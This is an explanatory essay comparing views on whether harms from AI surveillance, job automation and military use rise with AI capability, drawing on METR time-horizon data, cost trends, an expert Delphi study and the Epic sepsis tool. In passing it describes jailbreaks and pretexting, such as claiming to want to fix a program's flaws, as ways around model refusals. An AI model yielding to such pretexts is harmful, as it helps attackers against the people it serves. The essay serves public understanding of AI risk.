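# How harms from AI surveillance, automation and military use change as AI improves

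## What the question is and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that would otherwise require human perception, language or judgment. Governments use it to pick out faces in camera footage and sort through messages. Firms use it to write code and answer customers, work they used to pay people to do. Armed forces use it to propose targets and steer drones. All of these uses can harm people, through wrongful arrests, lost jobs or civilian deaths. AI systems have improved quickly in the past few years, and researchers disagree about how this affects the harm. Some expect harm to grow with every gain in capability. Others think it depends mostly on who adopts the systems, under what laws and for what purpose, so a better system might do more harm, less, or about the same.

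Surveillance, job loss and war are different kinds of harm. A layoff, unlike a missile strike on the wrong house, is usually legal and often benefits someone. But the need for human labor used to limit all three. A secret police force needed officers to listen to calls, an employer needed staff, and a general needed soldiers willing to fire. AI can do some of that labor. In all three cases, the AI system mostly does what its owner wants, and the harm comes from the owner's aims or tolerance of mistakes. This is different from the worry that AI systems might act against their makers.

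Surveillance, automation and military use also draw on the same technical progress. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes AI as a likely general purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity, meaning one that people use unusually widely, that prompts further inventions and that has a lot of room to improve. A model that gets better at reading contracts for a law firm probably gets better at reading letters for an intelligence agency, whether or not anyone intended that.

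### Near-term and long-term concerns

In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on how AI would affect society. The Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with threats to humanity's survival, drafted the letter. It came with a research agenda by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, whose short-term priorities included jobs lost to automation, autonomous weapons and the privacy problems of machines that can interpret large stores of personal data. The agenda listed the control of machines much more intelligent than people separately, as a long-term priority.

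In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, covers surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons and the end of work as we know it in a single chapter on misuses of AI. Most of the rest of the book is about how to keep control of very capable machines.

By then "near-term" and "long-term" had become the names of two camps, and some researchers thought this was a mistake. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), argued that the two sets of concerns are connected and that the connections deserved more attention than the divide. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), argued that people who use these labels conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how long its effects last, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

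Face recognition can be both a near-term and a long-term harm. It exists now, which makes it near-term. But a government could use it to entrench itself for generations, and Clarke and Whittlestone count an impact as long-term if people still feel it perhaps a hundred years later. Their examples include a totalitarian regime that AI helps to persist. Calling surveillance, job loss and military use "near-term harms" also implies that they are problems of today's systems and will stay roughly the same size, but that is disputed.

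### Capability, adoption and harm

*Capability* is what an AI system can do, how reliably and at what cost, whether or not anyone uses it. *Adoption* is the spread of a capability's use among firms, agencies and armed forces. *Growth in harm* is a rise over time in the number or severity of injuries from a use of AI.

Harm from AI can grow for years without any improvement in capability, because agencies are still adopting existing products. A face-matching program used only on a researcher's laptop harms nobody. If 5,000 police stations install the same program, it will probably harm some people. A chart in which AI capability and harm both rise therefore does not show whether improved capability caused the increase in harm.

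A simple identity helps to keep the parts separate:

harm = number of uses × share of uses that injure × severity of each injury

This holds by definition, as long as severity means average severity, and it predicts nothing. But it shows that better AI can push the factors in opposite directions. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 face searches a year and 1 in 100 leads to the arrest of the wrong person, for a total of 10 wrongful arrests. The force then buys a system that makes this mistake only once in 1,000 searches. Because the new system is cheap and officers trust it, they run 50,000 searches a year, which lead to 50 wrongful arrests. Harm is five times larger even though the error rate is ten times lower. If the force had run only 5,000 searches, there would have been 5 wrongful arrests, half the original number. With severity fixed, harm rises whenever the number of uses grows by a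 larger factor than the share of uses that cause injury falls.

The share of uses that injure people differs from the error rate because correct results can injure people too. When a government searches for protesters to jail, a correct match causes the injury, so a more accurate system raises the share. Layoffs work similarly, since an employer is more likely to cut a job because software does it well than because software does it badly. Some injuries do not come from any single use. People who stay away from a demonstration because a camera might recognize them have lost something even if nobody ever runs the search. The identity also does not account well for accumulative risk, which is danger that builds up from many smaller harms with no single decisive event.

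### Four ways harm could depend on capability

With capability on the horizontal axis of a graph and harm on the vertical, at least four curves are possible.

- Harm rises steadily. Each cut in the cost of transcribing phone calls lets a security agency listen to more of them.
- Harm has a *threshold*, a level of capability below which it is small and above which it rises sharply. Software that does nine-tenths of a bookkeeper's job leaves the bookkeeper employed, and software that does the last tenth as well does not.
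- Harm rises and then falls. Police ignore a face matcher that is nearly always wrong, make wrongful arrests with one that is often right, and make fewer with one that is almost never wrong.
- Harm has no relation to capability. In a city that bars its police from using face recognition, and enforces the bar, the software can improve as much as it likes.

These patterns are harder to tell apart in data than on a graph. If firms replace their bookkeepers at different thresholds of AI capability, the total across thousands of firms can look like a steady rise, although no single firm experienced one. A gradual change can also look sudden, because most measures of capability are test scores, which rank systems without showing how far apart they are. Nobody really knows whether going from 60 to 70 percent on an exam is as big a step as going from 70 to 80, and changing the spacing of scores on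 the horizontal axis can turn a gentle slope into a sudden jump. It can't turn a rise into a fall, however, so claims about the direction of harm are more reliable than claims about its steepness.

### How fast capability is moving

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

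The method goes roughly as follows, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

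p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon. The horizon for 80 percent success follows from the same two numbers and equals h divided by 4^(1/β). It is therefore not an independent measurement, a point on which METR is open.

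In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of a little under an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in twenty months is slightly slower, at about five doublings, or one every four months. But the 50-minute and 27-hour figures come from different task sets, and METR had warned that its older set was unreliable above 16 hours, so the difference in pace matters little.

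The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. In January METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Two months later METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. The analysis did not test whether METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that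 could also change the doubling time.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do every 27-hour job. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with no background in the project could do in the time, and it expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. In one follow-up, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Time horizons are at best indirect evidence about surveillance and war, because they do not measure how well a system recognizes a face in a crowd or tells a soldier from a farmer.

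A time horizon measured at 50 percent success also gives little information about tasks that need high reliability. METR notes that some tasks are not worth automating below a 98 percent success rate. To measure a 99 percent horizon, METR would need around 300 varied tasks in each band of task length, but its whole suite held about 230 in March 2026. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI takes over. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes more human time to fix.

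Gains on tidy, checkable tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, is another attempt to measure performance on something closer to paid work.

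The sharpest criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use on their own research. At 80 percent success, the derived horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, which implies internal horizons of around ten minutes. The comparison is not entirely fair to METR, because Naam gets the longer horizons by converting scores on a different index, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, correcting for these problems would have to make a very large difference to close a gap of more than thirtyfold. Both results can be true, because capability on well-specified software tasks is growing extremely fast, while capability on messy work starts from a much lower base and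 may be growing more slowly.

Cost is the other part of capability, and it has fallen even faster than performance has risen. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that a score of 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

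The 13-fold figure is an average of widely varying rates. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but less than fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold a year at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected in the comments that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall may come from investors' money rather than better technology.

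Even with a generous allowance for all that, the price has fallen enormously. Answering a million of those exam questions would have cost $300,000 at the start of 2025 and about $400 by the middle of 2026. For an agency with a million intercepted messages to sort, a price cut that large probably increases the number of uses more than a few extra points of accuracy would. It doesn't reduce the salary of the analyst who has to read whatever the system flags.

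## The view that harm grows with each gain in capability

A government that has to pay people to read messages will read fewer of them, so the expense gives some protection against surveillance. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, argues that many abuses are rare because they take a lot of human work. Language models can do that work for much less money, he says, and they don't object to it. If he is right, harm should grow with each gain in capability, because each gain replaces more of the labor that made abuse expensive.

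### Cheap labor that does not refuse

Carlini's simplest example is phishing, in which a criminal writes to someone to trick them into handing over a password or money. Most phishing is crude and few people fall for it. Spear phishing works better, because the attacker studies one person and poses as that person's boss, bank or friend. But it takes hours or days of work per victim, so attackers save it for people with a lot to lose. A model could read everything a person has posted and keep up a long correspondence with them at a tiny fraction of the cost.

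Carlini doesn't use algebra, but the argument fits in one line. An attack is worth making when

p × v > c

where c is the cost per target, p is the chance of success and v is what a success brings in. Suppose a spear-phishing attempt costs $300 in labor and works one time in 20. Then only people who would lose more than $6,000 are worth the trouble. If a model cuts the cost to $3, the cutoff falls to $60, and nearly everyone with a bank account is worth attacking. A more persuasive model raises p, which lowers the cutoff further. Cheaper AI and better AI push the same way, and that is the best reason to expect harm to rise with every gain. The effect does run out eventually. Once almost everyone is worth attacking, another price cut adds few new victims.

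The history of surveillance looks similar. Carlini writes that in 1900 a government needed a team to follow a dissident through the streets. By the 1950s one person could monitor many telephone lines. Today software can track someone across thousands of cameras and turn phone calls into searchable text, but part of the work still requires expensive human labor. He expects language models to take over much of that work.

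Cheap monitoring would also let governments enforce laws that they now enforce only occasionally. Most drivers sometimes break the speed limit, but they usually get away with it because a police officer has to be there to see it. In a country of 50 million, a monitoring system that wrongly flagged one person in 5,000 would flag 10,000 people by mistake. Such mistakes probably wouldn't stop a government that wanted the system. Carlini doubts that officials would care about wrongly flagging one person in a few thousand if they could justify it somehow.

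Human staff can also refuse. Someone who reads strangers' messages for a living may come to think the work is wrong and quit or tell a journalist. A model won't, and the official who runs it sees only totals, such as the number of students deported. Carlini similarly argues that every extra member of a criminal plot is one more person who might go to the police. If each of n people independently has a chance q of refusing or talking, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^n. With q at 2 percent, that chance is about 13 percent for an operation with 100 staff and about 90 percent for one with five.

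Staff don't decide independently of one another, though. Agencies screen people for loyalty, and someone who sees colleagues comply is more likely to comply. Secret police forces have rarely run short of recruits. So refusal probably restrains abuse less than cost does, at least in states that already repress people. Refusal may matter more in a democracy, where leaks can end a program.

AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, but Carlini gives two reasons not to rely on this. First, people can use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Second, a model usually can't tell who is asking or why, so someone who wants to break into a program can ask for help finding its flaws and claim to want to fix them. A government that trains its own model can just leave out the refusal training.

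### Harms in order of the capability they need

Each of these harms assumes models of a certain quality, and Carlini puts them in order:

- Phishing and similar attacks at scale need models about as good as those of March 2025.
- Mass surveillance probably needs slightly better ones.
- Mass unemployment needs models that are quite a bit better.
- Catastrophes need models far better still. His examples include one person making a bioweapon with AI help, and AI systems that eliminate humanity.

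Carlini calls the last group "just another point on the same spectrum", though many researchers treat it as a separate subject or as science fiction. He thinks these catastrophes are less likely than the lesser harms and would come after them, because a system able to cause them would need a lot of intelligence and freedom to act without human review. In his view, people who fear for their privacy and those who fear extinction therefore have reason to work together, and rules made for the early harms could later be extended to the worse ones.

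The list describes several separate thresholds, although together they could still add up to a fairly steady rise in harm. Harms also may not happen in the order they become possible, since a country could ban mass surveillance but allow mass layoffs. Carlini admits that the list would be little use as a warning if models went from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks, because nobody would have time to learn from the smaller harms. If progress is slow, people might see the smaller harms and still do nothing.

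On jobs, he gives at least a 10 percent chance that US unemployment passes 10 percent within five years if nobody intervenes. He compares this to banks, which make customers go through automated menus before they reach a person because the menus are cheaper, even though they are worse. Employers may likewise replace staff with a model that does the job less well, as long as customers put up with it, so jobs could be lost before AI reaches human level.

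One of Carlini's worries doesn't fit the view very well. He expects firms to give models work they can't do reliably, such as screening tenants or job applicants, and he thinks millions of small mistakes will add up to a very large harm. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, so the total harm would grow only if use of the models rose faster than their error rate fell.

### What GPT-2 shows about the view's predictions

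Carlini used to disagree with this view. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model, and he went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He says he was basically correct, since GPT-2 harmed nobody, but he now thinks that was only because the model was too incompetent to do harm. He says the people who said that later models could be dangerous were right.

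The view's record is mixed. People who feared GPT-2 itself were wrong about how dangerous it was, even if they were right that danger grows with capability. And a forecast that harm will come at some higher level of capability can't be proved wrong, because whenever no harm appears, its defenders can answer that the models aren't good enough yet. In 2019 the view gave no way to tell whether the dangerous level was one generation of models away or ten. GPT-2 is also weak evidence because hardly anyone relied on it for anything important, so its harmlessness fits equally well with the idea that harm follows adoption.

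The 2025 ordering is better because events could contradict it. Mass unemployment before any large wave of AI phishing would contradict it, and so would several years of flat phishing losses while models far better than those of March 2025 were cheap and widely available. The unemployment forecast is harder to score. A 10 percent chance of disaster leaves up to a 90 percent chance that it won't happen, so an ordinary job market in 2030 would hardly count against Carlini.

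### Amodei on surveillance, weapons and work

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from a much higher level of capability. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be only a year or two away, though it could also take considerably longer. He said he was not presenting any of the risks as certain, or even likely.

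Amodei agrees with Carlini that repression is limited now because autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocrat with powerful AI would not depend on them. The AI could probably break into most computers, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly.

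He thinks the law in democracies also has gaps here. He says it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in public places. Until recently the recordings would have been of little use, because nobody could have sorted through them. With AI, the government could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. The gain in capability would then remove a protection without any change in the law.

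Amodei fears armies that need very few people. Millions of armed drones under AI control could defeat another country's forces or follow every citizen at home. His main concern is "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could run a drone army and order it to fire on a crowd without anyone else having to agree. In March, Business Today (2026) reported his warning that a single leader could control 10 million drones. But he does not want democracies to give up such weapons. He regards domestic mass surveillance as illegitimate, but thinks autonomous weapons could help to defend Ukraine or Taiwan.

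In Amodei's account of work, most gains in capability help workers and only the last few hurt them, so harm does not rise steadily. He writes that farmers gained when machines first took over parts of farming. Even if machines do 90 percent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, and their wages may go up. Employment collapses only when machines do nearly everything. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the share is now in the low single digits.

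Displaced farmers found other work, but Amodei thinks workers displaced by AI probably won't. He argues that AI is improving faster than people can retrain, and at many kinds of mental work at once, so a junior banker who loses a job can't easily move into law or consulting. He also expects AI to be good at whatever new jobs appear. Companies find the tasks their models do badly and train the next models on them, so the gaps that used to leave work for people may close within months. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though in the 2026 essay he agreed that it was probably not displacing jobs yet. He accepts that many firms will be slow to adopt AI, but thinks this will only delay job losses, because startups that use AI will either help those firms change or take their customers.

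Carlini and Amodei are not independent sources. Carlini wrote his essay in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, which Amodei runs. The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. A critic in Current Affairs argues that Amodei's reasoning leads to an arms race, because it justifies building dangerous weapons before autocracies do. An alarming account of what AI will soon be able to do is also good advertising for a company that sells AI. However, Amodei includes AI companies among the groups he worries about, and readers can check whether the cost of labor limits abuse without trusting either man.

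### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may change their answers after reading one another's reasons. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

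If nothing changes, the experts give AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15.1 to 27.5 percent. They give the concentration of power and wealth an 18 percent chance. With cost-effective efforts, these figures fall to 12 and 11 percent, and the figure for inequality and unemployment is also 11 percent. The study groups surveillance with disinformation and other attempts at mass influence, and 22.1 percent of the experts put this combined risk among their top three concerns, behind only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent) and the concentration of power (23.5 percent).

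A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or something comparable, such as a total surveillance state. These outcomes are not equally bad. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. A million people is less than 1 percent of the American workforce. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, notes that the experts were told to use the highest severity level when several kinds of harm were possible, so financial losses alone could determine a rating. An 11 percent chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment is therefore a much weaker claim than an 11 percent chance of mass unemployment.

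The probabilities may also be too high. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher odds to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Only 84 of the 272 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, a category that ranges from state weapons programs to lone hackers. The figures can't be added together, because the risks overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out. In the same release, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat a 10 percent risk as intolerable. Even if the experts' estimates were several times too high, the risk would still be intolerable by those industries' standards.

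None of this tests whether harm rises with capability. The experts gave one estimate for a five-year period in which both AI and its adoption will change, and nobody asked them how it would differ if models stopped improving. The difference between the two scenarios is more informative. The experts expect modest efforts to cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by about two-fifths, so they don't think capability alone decides the outcome, though they still expect a large risk to remain. The size of this reduction is only a rough guide, because each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be.

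### From falling cost to actual harm

The view holds only if falling costs lead to actual use. Costs are clearly falling. Carlini wrote that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years, or a little under fivefold a year, and Roodman's later estimate for Epoch AI is about 13-fold a year. There is less evidence about use. According to Carlini, the US government said in March 2025 that it would use AI to look for students to deport. Business Today cites reports that US forces used language models in Venezuela and the Middle East to process intelligence that once required large teams of analysts. Both cases fit the view, but neither shows how many more people were harmed as a result. Experiments in which models unmask pseudonymous accounts show even less about use, since they measure only what is possible.

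Use can also lag capability by years and then rise suddenly. By Carlini's figures, the self-driving car company Waymo went from 10,000 weekly rides to 150,000 between November 2023 and November 2024, after about a decade of work. Cheap analysis may also not be enough by itself. A government that can list a million dissidents still needs police to arrest them, unless it settles for punishments that software can carry out, such as freezing their bank accounts.

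The view also requires that protections fail to keep up. Sometimes they catch up after a delay. Carlini's history describes how wiretapping got bad enough in the United States that Congress and the courts limited it. But AI may leave less time for this. Amodei wrote in a later essay on policy that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses.

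AI can also make protection cheaper. For example, a bank can use it to catch phishing emails. Amodei argues that defenders need AI about as powerful as the attackers have. A bank may be able to buy that, but citizens whose own government is watching them probably can't. The government that would have to pass a law to protect them also gains from the surveillance. Saeri and colleagues mention the possibility that people will lose the power to demand protection as states and employers come to need their work less, which other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

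## The view that adoption and institutions set the pace

New technologies usually take a long time to come into wide use, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the same of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades, even if the models keep improving quickly. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people and institutions decide what happens with it, and that earlier technologies are a good guide to how long its effects will take. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean minor. If they are right, harm from AI should grow about as fast as organizations change.

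### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people tend to group together as AI progress. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* is the development of products that use those methods. *Adoption*, in their narrow sense, is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider process by which use spreads. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms start using the tool.

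Something different slows each stage, and each needs its own measure. The measures below come from slides by Narayanan for the World Bank.

| Stage | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires experiments on people | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Where errors are costly, developers can't test products quickly | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
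| Adoption | People need time to change their habits and learn a product's risks | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Organizations and laws have to change, which often takes collective agreement | Economic statistics |

By this scheme, METR's time horizons measure only the first stage.

Self-driving cars show how slow the second stage can be. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. This took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a similar loop by playing against itself, needed only hours because losing a game harms no one. For the last stage, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century even though the drawbacks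 of not modernizing are obvious.

Some arithmetic shows why a slow stage matters so much. Suppose a capability takes 20 years to transform an industry: 4 years of invention and product development, then 16 of adoption and diffusion. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls only from 20 years to 16.4. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the process by a factor s, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

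1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI can speed up only a share f of a process, it can't make the whole process more than 1/(1 − f) times faster, however much it speeds up that share. With f at 20 percent, the limit is 1.25 times. The numbers are made up and real stages overlap, but much of the disagreement about AI's effects is about how large f is.

### Prediction tools and the sepsis case

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit another crime or which child is at risk of abuse. In an earlier paper, they listed about 50 such applications. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They think safety is a major reason for this, because it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will behave in every situation.

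Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells medical-records software, made the tool and put its accuracy at 76 to 83 percent. The AI Incident Database reproduces the results of an independent test in JAMA Internal Medicine, which covered 38,455 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The tool flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis and missed the other 67 percent. Of its 6,971 alerts, 88 percent were false alarms. It still classified about 80 percent of all patients correctly, because most did not have sepsis and got no alert, but a tool that never raised an alarm would have been right 93 percent of the time.

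Many hospitals had already trusted this model, although the case is meant to show why hospitals are slow to trust complicated ones. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had put it into use since 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration did not have to review it first, and no formal system monitored it across sites. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency* adds that Epic paid some hospitals up to $1 million to adopt the tool, and that Epic's trade secret claim prevented independent tests.

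The sepsis tool is good evidence that a product can do much worse in practice than in its maker's tests, but it gives little support to the claim that safety concerns keep bad products out. It does fit another part of the view, because the harm came from adoption and a better tool would probably have harmed fewer patients.

### Evidence on how fast AI spreads

The rapid uptake of chatbots seems to count against this view. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that although 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens (2026) objects that the survey behind these figures leaves out companies that connect their own software directly to a model. She also thinks smartphones and social media, which spread in years rather than decades, are a better comparison for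 AI than the personal computers Narayanan and Kapoor use.

Hours of use are a bad measure for surveillance, though they may be a reasonable one for office work. A single official can have a model sort a million messages in an afternoon, which would hardly show up in a survey of work hours.

A forecast from 2021 is better evidence for the view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, tried to predict what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he later conceded to one of them that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly did not even get the direction right. If AI's capabilities determined its effects on society, his technical accuracy should have helped him predict those effects better. He is only one forecaster, but the fear that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections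 has not come true either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, and chatbots' harmful effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers.

### The 2026 restatement

The view has changed somewhat as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They still hold that the speed of human and organizational change, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. Their post also announces STABL, a nonprofit they are founding to study these bottlenecks, so it partly promotes their own research.

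The biggest change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own progress by automating AI research. The 2025 essay gave it little space, but measuring progress toward it is now the first item on their research agenda. They still doubt that it is close, because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

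The post sorts opinions about AI on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. People at the top left think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism. People at the bottom right treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves at the top right because they take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

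Kapoor and colleagues use new medicines to show the difference. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone at the bottom right answers that drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials, and usually stops there. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but also ask how to make them faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations.

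Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives at the top left, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capability as the main way to keep society safe. That placement is only partly fair to Amodei, who expects many firms to adopt AI slowly. It is less fair to the critics, who may want slower AI precisely because institutions are slow. Slower progress would leave fewer years in which the technology is far ahead of the law. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, and object mainly to people who would do nothing more.

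### What the view predicts for surveillance, work and war

On this view, harm from surveillance would depend mostly on budgets, access to data and law. Two police forces with the same face-matching program but different rules would make very different numbers of wrongful arrests. Harm would also keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving. The view doesn't imply that these harms will be mild, and the 2025 essay lists mass surveillance and support for authoritarian governments among AI's large-scale risks.

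Job losses should come gradually and later than test scores suggest. In the long run, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work. But they think people will still have plenty to do, including controlling the AI systems. A sudden rise in unemployment across many occupations would count heavily against their view. Slow change can still cause harm. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarizing their argument, notes that technologies normally displace some jobs and go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

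On this view, an army with the best models would gain little until it had trained its soldiers and changed how its commanders work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions shifted power toward the countries that spread a technology widely through their economies, which were not always the ones that pioneered it. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than a spending race. He puts AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. That figure may be misleading, though, because AI is getting cheaper so fast that a small budget can buy a lot of analysis.

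### Uses without civilian safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their 2025 essay because it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics, so what they say about arms races applies to civilian ones. They define an arms race as competitors deploying more and more powerful AI without adequate oversight, and they worry more about races to deploy AI products than about races to invent new methods. They think such races would be confined to particular sectors, and they recommend separate rules for each sector. They also point out that nuclear power never had an arms race, although nuclear weapons did. The effects of nuclear accidents were local, and the backlash held the industry back in many countries.

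A backlash like that requires people who know what has happened to them and can do something about it. A patient can sue a hospital, and an unhappy customer can go elsewhere. Someone whose messages an intelligence agency reads in secret can't do either, because they don't know it is happening. The agency's mistakes are secret too, so outsiders can't test its software as they tested Epic's at Michigan. In a war, the people who live near a target have no say in what the other side's army buys.

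Armed forces have their own safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces them to the Cold War, when analysts worked out acceptable levels of risk for nuclear systems. The paper argues that AI companies and some AI safety organizations are now pushing for different levels and using a supposed arms race to justify them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also says in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that talk of a race with China is helping military AI avoid scrutiny.

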